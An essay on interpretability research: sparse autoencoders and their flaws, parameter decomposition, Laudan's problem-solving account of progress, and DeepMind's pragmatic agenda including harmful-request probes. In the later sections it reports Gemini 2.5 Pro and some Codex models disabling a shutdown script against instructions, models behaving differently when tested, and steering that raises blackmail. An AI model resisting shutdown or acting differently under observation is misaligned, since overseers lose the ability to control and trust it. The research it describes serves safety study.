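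The penalty matters because there are many ways to build a vector from more directions than it has dimensions. In the pentagon, feature 2 produces the activity (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rebuild this exactly from item 2 alone, with strength 1, or from items 1 and 3, with strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, using item 2 alone still gives the lowest penalty, this time with strength 0.62, and the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the toy model.

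Whether this solution came from within the programme depends on where we draw its boundary. Sharkey points out that sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that SAEs belong to, was already well known in computational neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field had used it in 1996. Neuroscientists had also been observing polysemantic neurons since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". If interpretability is a branch of neuroscience, as he argues, its researchers were catching up with their own field; otherwise, they borrowed the solution from another. It seems more important that the method fits the hypothesis. If features are sparse, overlapping directions, searching for such directions is the obvious thing to try.

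Dictionary learning also worked, at least by the standards of the time. From 2023, several groups reported dictionary items in language models that each seemed to respond to one recognisable thing. Sharkey counts the years from 2022 as a second wave.

Moving from neurons to SAEs had two drawbacks. A neuron-by-neuron description is long and hard to read, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, observe that it is a perfectly accurate account of the network's behaviour. An SAE reconstructs the activity only approximately, and nobody has explained what the remainder contains. Researchers can also follow the weights directly from one neuron to the next, but the items in neighbouring SAE dictionaries have no such ready-made connections.

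### The anomalies that sparse autoencoders brought

One new anomaly was shrinkage, a tendency to report features as weaker than they are. It follows directly from the loss. Suppose that a single item is active and already points in the right direction, so that only its strength f remains to be chosen. If the true strength is a, training minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative of the loss with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9 rather than at the correct value, f = 1. At f = 1, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.2, for a total loss of 0.2. At f = 0.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A true strength of 0.2 is recovered as 0.1, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero.

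Researchers mostly fixed this problem. Some removed the penalty and let the autoencoder keep only a fixed number of its strongest items, so training no longer pushed it to understate them. Others penalized an item for being active, regardless of how strongly. These fixes came from several groups within a short time and kept the idea of a sparse dictionary intact.

Feature splitting has been harder to get rid of. Researchers who train a larger dictionary often find that several narrow items have replaced a broad one. Suppose that a model's activity points in slightly different directions for algebra and geometry, 20 degrees apart. A single item for mathematics, halfway between them, misses each by 10 degrees and leaves a squared error of sin² 10° ≈ 0.03 for activity of length 1. Two separate items leave no error, and still only one is active at a time. Splitting the item therefore lowers the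 loss, whether or not the network processes algebra and geometry differently. As a result, the list of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Chanin and colleagues reported a related problem, feature absorption, in 2024. For example, a model might represent "begins with S" and "snake" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the word is "snake". An autoencoder with one item for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. If its snake item instead points diagonally between the two directions, that item alone can rebuild the same activity with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The general item for S then stays silent on "snake" but still responds to other words that begin with S. A researcher who tested it on a hundred words might miss the exception, which would matter a good deal if the item were supposed to detect deception.

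Both problems have partial fixes. For example, in 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed nested dictionaries, in which each smaller dictionary has to rebuild the activity on its own. This favors keeping the broad items during training, but researchers still have to choose the dictionary sizes.

Small dictionaries also miss some features, while the items in large ones may not be basic units. Braun and colleagues mention an item for Einstein whose direction is similar to those of items related to Germany, physics and famous people. It is unclear whether Einstein is a feature in this model or a combination of three others. Splitting suggests that large dictionaries divide features too finely, but this example suggests that some of their items should be divided further.

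To settle such cases, researchers would need a definition of "feature". Braun and colleagues go through three that people have considered:

- If a feature is any function of the input, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat".
- If it is a property that people can interpret, then whatever people do not yet understand cannot be a feature. Bushnaq's entropy-tracking unit would not have represented one until somebody invented the concept of entropy.
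- If it is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, the definition explains the parts of one network by the parts of another.

Sharkey adds other anomalies. Some features seem to need several dimensions, and nobody knows in general how to find their boundaries. The second wave also has no explanation of why features are arranged as they are, and no agreed account of what it means for a representation to extend over several layers. By 2025, these problems and the mixed results on practical tasks had led him to think the second wave was in crisis, although he acknowledged that some researchers were still content with it and doing good work.

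### Splitting weights instead of activity

An SAE decomposes a network's activations, which are the result of its computation. Braun and colleagues proposed decomposing the weights that perform the computation instead. They start from the idea that a network should not need all its machinery for every input. If some of its weights store the fact that the sky is blue, switching them off should not affect how it processes a sentence about tax law.

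They treat all the weights as one long vector θ and look for parts P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of the same length, that meet three demands:

- **Faithful:** the parts add up to θ.
- **Minimal:** on any one input, the network needs as few of the parts as possible to produce its usual output.
- **Simple:** each part contains as little machinery as possible. In practice, this means that it reads from and writes to few directions and extends over few layers.

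Each demand rules out an easy way of meeting the others. A single part equal to θ is faithful, and no input needs more than one part, but that part is as complicated as the whole network. If every weight is a separate part, the parts are faithful and simple, but an ordinary input needs a great many of them.

The solution for the pentagon is to split the matrix W into five parts, one for each feature. Each part keeps its feature's column and has zeros in the other four, so the parts add up to W. If only feature 3 is present, the third part is enough, because the other columns contribute only interference, which b and ReLU remove. Each part is also as simple as a matrix can be, since it reads from one direction and writes to one. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, could not find these five parts because it gives at most two for a matrix with two rows.

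If a real network could be decomposed like this, several anomalies would disappear. Researchers could define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism devoted to it, whether or not people understood it. A mechanism could span several layers or dimensions without special treatment. Since the parts must add up to the original weights, the decomposition could not leave anything out.

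Both Sharkey and Braun et al. also expected the sum rule to prevent feature splitting. An SAE's dictionary can hold any number of items, but continually adding parts to a decomposition should eventually make their total wrong.

This argument has a hole. Imagine a weight of 1 that passes a signal on unchanged for cats, dogs and horses. The correct decomposition has one part, equal to 1. A misleading one has a separate part for each animal, each equal to 1, and a leftover part equal to −2 that no animal needs. The parts still add up to the original weight (1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1), and each input needs only one of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, which is just a lookup table with a separate part for every training example and one more to correct the sum. A commenter under Sharkey's post had raised a similar worry in 2025,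 that researchers might be left with one big part that nobody can explain.

The remedy is to be stricter about which parts count as unneeded. If the dog part has no role when the input is a cat, switching it on or off should not change the output. In the dishonest decomposition it does, because switching on the cat and dog parts together doubles the signal. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore weakened the supposedly unneeded parts by random amounts during training and required the output to stay the same. In the 2026 work, Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the combination of changes that damages the output most, and made robustness to such changes a fourth requirement.

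This looks more like a correction than an ad hoc patch, because it specifies what "not needed" should have meant from the start. Still, it took two more papers to fulfill a promise that had sounded complete in early 2025. A reviewer who had accepted the original argument would have been right about the direction of the work, but for the wrong reason.

### From toy models to language models

When Braun and colleagues tried the first version of the method on the pentagon, it found five parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were on average only 0.89 times as long as the true columns. This was the same kind of shrinkage seen in SAEs, whose problems the method was meant to avoid. They suspected that the penalty for complicated parts caused the shrinkage. The method also took a lot of compute and often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. The stochastic version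 from June 2025 raised the ratio to 0.993 and needed less tuning.

Another toy model, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, showed that researchers can be unsure of the ground truth even in a network they trained themselves. In January 2025, the first method split the matrix that reads from the neurons into about 100 parts, one for each function. In June, the newer method identified the whole matrix as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier answer was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, but say they were originally unsure which answer was correct. Recovering the known mechanisms of a toy model is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because here the researchers changed their minds about what the mechanisms were.

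Later in the year, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) described attempts to decompose a two-layer transformer and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. For GPT-2, the data consisted of two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, training might create a new, smaller computation in unused parts instead of revealing the one in the original model. The result could look simple but explain a different network from the one being studied.

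The 2026 work by Bushnaq and colleagues was the first to decompose a whole language model, apart from the matrices that convert words to and from numbers. The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and they had trained it themselves. The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one. On average, the model needed 205 of them for each token (a word or a fragment of a word).

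Their test for feature splitting is the best evidence that the approach solves one of the anomalies in practice. They ran the decomposition with the original number of available pieces, then with half, twice and four times as many. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), and sparsity and accuracy remained about the same. For comparison, they gave larger dictionaries to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used almost all the extra items.

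The decomposition also gave a usable account of a behaviour spread over several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Researchers often speak of a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, one head did this most clearly, but others did it too. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that spanned several heads and together produced the behaviour. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens fell in every head that had shown the behaviour.

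Other results are less encouraging. If the model runs with only the pieces that the decomposition marks as needed, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 percent of its training. If the other pieces are weakened at random instead of removed, the figure rises to 27 percent. The researchers also searched for combinations of "unneeded" pieces that do damage when switched off, and found that the right combination can completely change what the model says. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps.

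Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from circuits that play no real role. But they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and no general measure of simplicity. These gaps are new anomalies, and awkward ones, because the definition of a mechanism depends on both robustness and simplicity.

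The old anomaly of polysemanticity also reappeared in some decompositions, where single pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. The paper adds a penalty against pieces that are needed too often, which encourages training to separate the two computations, and reports that this works well enough in practice.

It is not yet clear how far the approach will scale. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a rival form of parameter decomposition to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, and to a single matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one intruder, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Random guessing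 would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition of weights | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, the 2026 method did little or no better than guessing. A competitor ran these tests, and the method is hard to tune and was designed to decompose a whole network rather than one matrix from the middle of it. Still, nobody has published a better result for it on models of that size.

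Cao and colleagues did well partly because they changed what the pieces have to do. They use an encoder like that of an SAE to decide which pieces are active, and they train the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. They dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces can be switched off in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. But those requirements were the reason to expect that feature splitting would end. As of late 2026, the version with the best argument behind it has worked on a small language model, but much of that argument doesn't apply to the version that scales.

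Researchers who switched to parameter decomposition today would also lose some existing explanations. Parameter decomposition has produced nothing comparable to the Dallas result, which came from features of a commercial model's activity. Even for the small model, Bushnaq and colleagues say that their graphs show which pieces influence which others, but not yet how the pieces combine to compute the output. These losses may well be temporary, but they matter to a researcher who needs to understand a large model this year.

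### Who decides what counts as an anomaly

The criterion works only if people agree on what needs explaining, and often they don't. Polysemantic neurons were a crisis for interpretability researchers but a familiar observation for neuroscientists. Someone who hopes to list the basic units of a network will see feature splitting as a serious failure, while someone who only wants a detector for harmful requests may accept narrow features or even prefer them. Whether something counts as an anomaly depends on the goal, so researchers with different goals will list different anomalies.

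The story of successive waves also comes from an interested party, since Sharkey leads the team behind parameter decomposition and co-authored its main papers. His 2025 post lists seven groups of anomalies and explains how parameter decomposition could, in theory, resolve six of them, all but the mixed record of SAEs on practical tasks. He is open about his part in the work and stresses that parameter decomposition is not yet a third wave. Even so, supporters of a different approach would probably have listed other problems.

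In the comments, Adam Shai tested the story by rewriting one of its passages. He replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" and presented the second wave as the new paradigm. The passage still made sense, so he asked why decomposing parameters should be so fundamentally different. Sharkey replied that the new approach was bound to resemble the second wave because it was designed mainly to solve that wave's anomalies, but that the two differed in important ways. Later results strengthen Shai's question. Cao and colleagues show that their own method of decomposing weights includes transcoders as a special case, although Sharkey's group treats transcoders as a way of decomposing activity.

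Another commenter objected that the history leaves out most research on explainable AI. The commenter said researchers there had already found fundamental weaknesses in earlier explanation methods, and that mechanistic interpretability kept running into the same ones. If so, the failures of SAEs were foreseeable, and the waves in the history correspond to when mechanistic interpretability researchers noticed these weaknesses.

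A reviewer can partly check whether a list of anomalies was drawn up to suit a solution by looking at when each anomaly was first reported. Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting in 2023, while they were promoting SAEs and more than a year before the first paper on parameter decomposition. Absorption was reported in 2024, and Elhage and colleagues were already discussing rival definitions of "feature" in 2022. So Sharkey did not invent these problems for his method to solve, but the dates don't show how much each problem matters. By Sharkey's own account, a disappointing result on a practical task tipped the second wave into crisis, and that is the one anomaly for which parameter decomposition offers no solution in theory.

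## Counting solved problems: Laudan's test and its weak points

Parameter decomposition may resolve most of the anomalies on Sharkey's list, but someone who cares mainly about practical tasks may think the one it leaves unresolved matters more than all the others. To reach an overall judgment, a reviewer has to measure these gains and losses on one scale, and Larry Laudan proposed one in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977).

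Laudan wanted a measure that scientists could use without knowing which theories are true. Replying to his critics in *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) argued that truth is an irrational goal for science because nobody would recognise a true theory or could tell whether they were getting closer to one. But scientists can tell whether a theory accounts for something that puzzled them, so Laudan judged theories by the problems they solve. This includes much of what other people mean by prediction, and Laudan (1997) remarked that others might call the ability to solve empirical problems a theory's explanatory or predictive power.

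### What goes on the list

Laudan mainly judged research traditions, which are families of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. An AI safety research agenda is a close equivalent. Moser (1991) details the account in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*.

Empirical problems are questions about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall. They come in three forms:

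- **Solved:** at least one theory has solved the problem.
- **Unsolved:** no theory has solved it.
- **Anomalous for a theory:** that theory has not solved it, but a rival has.

This is a narrower meaning of "anomaly" than the usual one. Under Laudan's definition, a problem that no theory has solved doesn't count against any of them. An anomaly also doesn't have to contradict a theory to raise doubts about it, and scientists can reasonably keep a theory despite its anomalies.

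Conceptual problems are faults in the theory itself. A theory has an internal one if it is vague, circular or self-contradictory, and an external one if it conflicts with another well-founded view. The conflict can be mild, as when two theories are consistent but implausible together, or when one is merely compatible with a neighbouring theory it ought to support.

Laudan also gave guidelines for weighting problems. A solved problem is more important if a rival has solved it, it has been an anomaly for another theory, it concerns processes that underlie others, or it is more general. An anomaly is more serious the further the prediction is from the result, and the longer the theory has failed to deal with it.

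A theory's problem-solving power, which Laudan called its effectiveness, is then:

effectiveness = weight of solved empirical problems − weight of anomalies − weight of conceptual problems

### Totals for acceptance, rates for pursuit

Laudan used the total to decide which theory to accept, and the rate at which it is rising to decide which to pursue. A new theory will usually have a low total because few people have worked on it. If scientists worked only on the theory with the highest total, no challenger would get the work it needs to catch up. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, describes this as the puzzle that Laudan introduced pursuit to solve.

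Laudan thought, for example, that the early Copernicans were right to work on Copernicus's theory but would have been wrong to accept it, since the evidence in the sixteenth century favoured its rivals. He also thought it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's version of continental drift in the 1930s, even though it is rational to accept a rather similar theory now.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Programme A is well established, and programme B is new. "Open problems" means anomalies and conceptual problems together, and each problem has a weight of 1 unless the table gives a different weight. A and B work on different questions, so solving a problem in one does not create an anomaly for the other.

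| Programme | Solved | Open problems | Total now | Total last year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, if its open problem has weight 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, A leads on acceptance by 4 to 2, and B leads on pursuit by 2 to 0. If we raise the weight of B's open problem to 3, B's total and its gain both fall to 0. A still leads on acceptance, but the two programmes now tie on pursuit, so changing the weight has removed the case for working on B without any new experiment.

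The scores change if A and B compete to answer the same questions. Last year, all ten of A's solved problems were anomalies for B, so B's total was −10. Suppose B has now solved three of these ten and has one new conceptual problem. Its total is 3 − 7 − 1 = −5. That is still far below A's, but B has gained 5 in a year, because each problem it solved both added a solution and removed an anomaly. A reviewer who looked only at the current totals would miss this gain and dismiss B.

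### A list for interpretability

Here is a short list for the sparse autoencoder programme as of late 2026, sorted into Laudan's categories.

| Problem | Category | Who would score it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Why single neurons respond to unrelated things | Solved, by the superposition hypothesis | Neuroscientists, who already knew the effect, may give it little weight |
| Items split when researchers enlarge the dictionary | Anomalous, if parameter decomposition has solved it | Someone who only wants a detector for harmful requests may refuse to count it |
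| No satisfactory definition of "feature" | Internal conceptual problem | Engineers may ignore it as long as the tool works |
| Apparent conflict with earlier findings about the weaknesses of explanation methods | External conceptual problem | Researchers who think those findings don't carry over will refuse to count it |
| Mixed results on practical tasks | Anomalous wherever a rival method does better | Someone who wants to understand networks may give it little weight |
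| Forecasting whether a model will deceive people once it has more power | Unsolved | A safety funder may consider it more important than everything else here |

Feature splitting was unsolved when researchers first reported it in 2023, so by Laudan's rules it didn't lower the score of SAEs. It became an anomaly only when a rival method avoided it, which arguably happened in 2026, when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model. The score therefore fell, although SAEs were no worse than before. A reviewer who cares only about large models could leave the score unchanged, on the grounds that nobody has solved the problem there yet.

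The last row is more worrying. No agenda can forecast deception in this way, so the problem doesn't lower any agenda's score. That makes sense if we only want to rank rivals, since a problem they all fail to solve can't separate them. But a safety funder also wants to know whether the best agenda is good enough, and every agenda's score could rise without any progress on the problem the funder cares about most.

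### How to divide a problem

We can't count problems until we know where one ends and the next begins. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (Koertge 1981) raises the possibility that every theory solves infinitely many problems. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for facts that people have already observed, and there are finitely many of those.

This reply rules out infinite scores, but the same observations can still give very different finite scores. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with three other places inside a language model, which could count as one solved problem or three. A group that has labelled 10,000 dictionary items could claim 10,000 solved problems. In the invented example, B's supporters could divide one of its three solved problems into three smaller ones. B would then have solved five problems, which would raise its gain from 2 to 4 and make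 its total equal to A's.

Laudan conceded that his account still needed clear criteria for dividing and weighting problems, and called it a sketch rather than a fully developed model. His guideline about generality helps a little. A reviewer could count the general question of how the model retrieves capitals once, and give only a little extra credit for each additional place. But people may still disagree about what the general question is.

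It can also be unclear whether somebody has solved a problem. For Laudan, a theory solves a problem if it and the starting conditions logically entail a description of the puzzling fact. He admitted that he had no version of this definition for statistical results, which are very common in interpretability. For example, Cao and colleagues measured how often a language model could pick out the intruding text. We can't use Laudan's definition to decide how high that rate must be before they have solved the problem of finding readable pieces.

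Koertge also objected to how Laudan decides what counts as a problem. He requires only that people believe something is a fact and think it needs explaining. Koertge imagines a neighbour who thinks little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why they are there. The scientific problem is surely why he sees them. Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake by trying to explain why a network represents Einstein as a basic unit when they should be asking why their dictionary has an item for Einstein.

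### Who sets the weights

Two reviewers who agree on the list may still weight its items differently because they want different things from the research. Laudan's guidelines don't remove this disagreement, and some favour one side. One guideline gives extra weight to basic processes, which favours people who want to find a network's smallest parts. Tan, who wanted to understand models in terms of their goals and beliefs, would have little reason to accept it.

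Weighting anomalies by age seems more neutral, but an anomaly's age depends on when we start counting. When sparse autoencoders arrived, the problem of polysemantic neurons was about seven years old if we count from its discovery in deep networks, or perhaps 25 if we count from its discovery in brains.

*Progress and Its Problems* also allows conflicts with religious or political doctrines to count against a theory. Koertge inferred that it would then have been rational to mark down Galileo and Darwin for contradicting entrenched ideologies. Laudan answered that such doctrines count only to the extent that they are empirically well founded. This restriction is sensible, but reviewers then have to agree on which doctrines are well founded before they can agree on the score.

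Nineteenth-century chemistry provides a test of the scheme. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), chemists preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids to Antoine Lavoisier's between 1840 and 1885, although Liebig's had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had only one. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, so he couldn't explain why hydrogen chloride, which contains none, forms an acid. A defender of Laudan could say, perhaps rightly, that this one problem was worse than Liebig's three, or that Liebig's theory solved more empirical problems. But if we decide how much each problem counts after we know which theory the chemists preferred, we can make the scheme fit almost any choice.

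Laudan's general answer is that scientists should judge rival theories by the best methodology available at the time, even if a later one replaces it. He denied that this lets them choose any methodology they like, since some principles are better supported than others. This is a good answer for a field with settled methods, but interpretability researchers are still arguing about which methods are sound, so they often can't appeal to an agreed standard.

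### Solving problems with a false theory

Under Laudan's definition, a false theory can solve problems. Koertge thinks this makes success far too easy. She imagines a patient in a madhouse who asks why he is Napoleon. Another patient explains that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and so was Napoleon. When the second patient asks why he has no white horse, the first says that people torment him by withholding it. Koertge argues that the two have made progress by Laudan's standard, because each answer entails the "fact" it is meant to explain.

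Laudan wanted to keep the principle. Scientists readily say that Ptolemy explained why planets appear to turn back, and that Newton explained why the Earth bulges at the equator, although they regard both theories as false. He also thought it would be circular to require that we know a theory is good before crediting it with solving problems, because we judge a theory partly by the problems it has solved.

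Laudan's account can also handle the madhouse example, because it counts conceptual problems against a theory. The patient's claim conflicts with much of what we know, starting with Napoleon's death in 1821, and these conflicts should easily outweigh the two problems it solves. But this defence depends on having plenty of established knowledge for a bad theory to conflict with. We know much less about the inside of a language model than about Napoleon, so a bad explanation of a network may keep a high score for years.

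Suppose a group compiles a lookup table of a model's answers to 1,000 prompts and calls it a theory of the model. The table entails every answer, so it solves 1,000 problems under Laudan's definition, although it explains nothing. Koertge raises the same difficulty by asking whether an almanac solves scientific problems about when the Moon will be full. Reviewers could address this by adding a rule to Laudan's test that gives credit only for cases the researchers didn't use to build their explanation. Such cases are close to what Lakatos and Zahar meant by new facts.

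Moser makes the related objection that ad hoc patches count as progress as long as they raise the score. Counting them isn't always a mistake. Several groups changed how they trained SAEs to reduce shrinkage, which made a useful tool more accurate, and they seem to deserve credit. Crediting them would be a mistake if every model needed a new patch. A reviewer can limit the credit for patches by counting each one as a small conceptual problem, but that again means choosing a weight.

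Moser also thinks Laudan's whole account is circular. Laudan defines rational choice by progress in solving problems, but he also says scientists need standards of rationality to decide which solutions are adequate. Testing solutions by entailment avoids part of this difficulty, since entailment doesn't depend on what scientists currently find satisfying. But *Progress and Its Problems* also says the standards for an adequate solution change over time, and it is hard to see how Laudan could keep both claims.

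Philosophers still defend the problem-solving approach. Islas (2014), in *Reevaluando el progreso científico como resolución de problemas*, rejects Alexander Bird's charge that it is regressive and counter-intuitive. Shan (2022), in *The Functional Approach*, treats progress as increased usefulness, and *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* (2022) gives credit for defining problems usefully as well as for solving them. This seems an improvement for young fields. Bricken and colleagues helped interpretability by describing feature splitting, but Laudan would have given them no credit because they hadn't solved a problem.

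### Fast progress on easy problems

A new method may solve problems quickly at first because its users start with the easy ones. Suppose programme B's three solved problems were the easiest in its area. Next year it solves one more and runs into two new difficulties, so its total falls from 2 to 1. A funder who had given B a ten-year grant because of its first year would be disappointed.

The early history of SAEs was a bit like this, with readable dictionary items coming first and most of the trouble later. Someone who backed SAEs in 2023 for their rate of progress didn't necessarily make a mistake. Laudan insists that what it is rational to accept depends on the evidence available at the time, and the same is surely true of what it is rational to pursue. But it would have been a mistake to assume that the early rate would continue.

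Laudan could reply that easy problems should have low weights, but they are hard to recognise in advance. A problem that good researchers in an old field have failed to solve for decades is probably hard, whereas a problem in a young field may be open only because nobody has tried it. The rate of progress also depends on how many people work on a programme. If A had two researchers and B had fifty, B's faster progress would be much less impressive, which is one reason later accounts weigh expected benefits against costs.

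Laudan's rule also gives no guidance on a programme that has only just started, because it has no rate of progress yet. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer look at how promising a theory is, including whether it can explain things its rivals can't. They give its existing anomalies much less attention when deciding whether to pursue it. In the invented example, if B's open problem is an anomaly, it would hardly matter whether its weight is 1 or 3. This approach is fairer to new programmes, but it brings back the risk of overrating new methods.

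### Finding the disagreement

The total depends on so many arbitrary choices that a funder shouldn't use it to rank applicants automatically. Writing down the list and the weights is still worthwhile. Suppose that two reviewers of programmes A and B agree on everything except the weight of B's open problem, which one sets at 1 and the other at 3. They can see from the list that they only need to discuss that problem, when they might otherwise have argued for an hour about whether B is "promising".

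They can also work out whether the disagreement matters. If the open problem has weight w, B's total and its gain are both 3 − w. B therefore leads on pursuit whenever w is less than 3, so reviewers who set w at 1 and at 2 should both support further work on B. The weight makes no difference to acceptance, because even if w is 0, B's total is 3 and A's is 4.

Sometimes the reviewers won't find weights they both accept. As Šešelja and colleagues point out, if one theory does better by one criterion and its rival by another, and we don't prefer either criterion, the two theories are incomparable. Reporting the separate scores is then more honest than combining them into a total.

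Reviewers should agree on how to divide the problems before they see the applicants' results, and then assign weights separately. Otherwise they can too easily favour a programme by counting its successes individually and lumping its failures together. Once they compare their lists, an experiment may settle some disagreements, such as whether parameter decomposition also avoids feature splitting in a large model. But no experiment can settle whether a funder should value understanding a network more than detecting harmful requests.

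## Practical tasks and simple baselines

Once a funder has prioritized detecting harmful requests, an experiment can show which method detects them best. It can also show whether an elaborate technique does better than a baseline, a simple existing method used for comparison.

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind proposed to judge most of its work in this way. The team had earlier hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards that goal. Meanwhile, current models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested.

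### A goal, a proxy and the simplest method

The team starts from a goal that would matter for safety if reached, which it calls a North Star. One example is to stop models from acting differently when people test them. Such goals usually concern future models, so researchers can't work on them directly. Instead, they pick a proxy task, a test they can run on today's models that stands in for the goal. In this example, they could take a current model that behaves better during tests and try to remove the difference.

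Researchers should check a proxy by asking whether success on it would change their minds about progress towards the goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different proxy. Suppose a lie detector detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It might score perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions and still miss every lie by a model that plans its deception carefully. DeepMind uses this example to illustrate Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it.

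Once the team has a proxy, it tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. It develops something more complicated only if these fail.

The team followed this rule when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always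 complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. Their explanation may not cover every model, since Palisade Research later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

When a project starts from curiosity, with no task in mind, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. After that, the researchers look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, again with a limit. The confirmation should make sense to someone outside interpretability. A dictionary item that seems to represent awareness of tests is weak evidence. Researchers have better evidence if they build a vector from prompts about tests and find that steering with it makes the model blackmail people more often.

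DeepMind is wary of exploring toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems. It is open to such projects if they have an especially convincing goal and proxy. Most work on parameter decomposition so far would have to meet this higher standard.

### Detecting harmful requests

The team had learned this caution partly from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 improving them on two measures: how closely they rebuild a model's activity and how few dictionary items they need. It now thinks it learned little from these scores. Zero error would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether anyone understands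 models better.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, including requests unlike those in the training data. The standard method is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at one layer and compares it with a threshold. A probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, even an accidental one. The researchers expected that a probe limited to a few readable dictionary items would be less likely to use accidental patterns, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar requests.

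The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a quoted harmful text. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections. These included two jailbreaks that weren't in the training data and new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a text in capitals.

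The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single dictionary item could fit even the training data well. An SAE probe using about 20 items could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

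The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity, the score fell by only about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar requests. An SAE's average error doesn't show whether the lost information is what a safety team needs.

The SAEs did help in one respect. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, so the linear probe won partly on data that an SAE had helped to clean. They might have found these flaws without the SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar ones with simple methods. They also found that SAEs occasionally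 won on single datasets, but that adding them to a combination of simple methods did not consistently improve results. However, Smith and colleagues mention that Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology.

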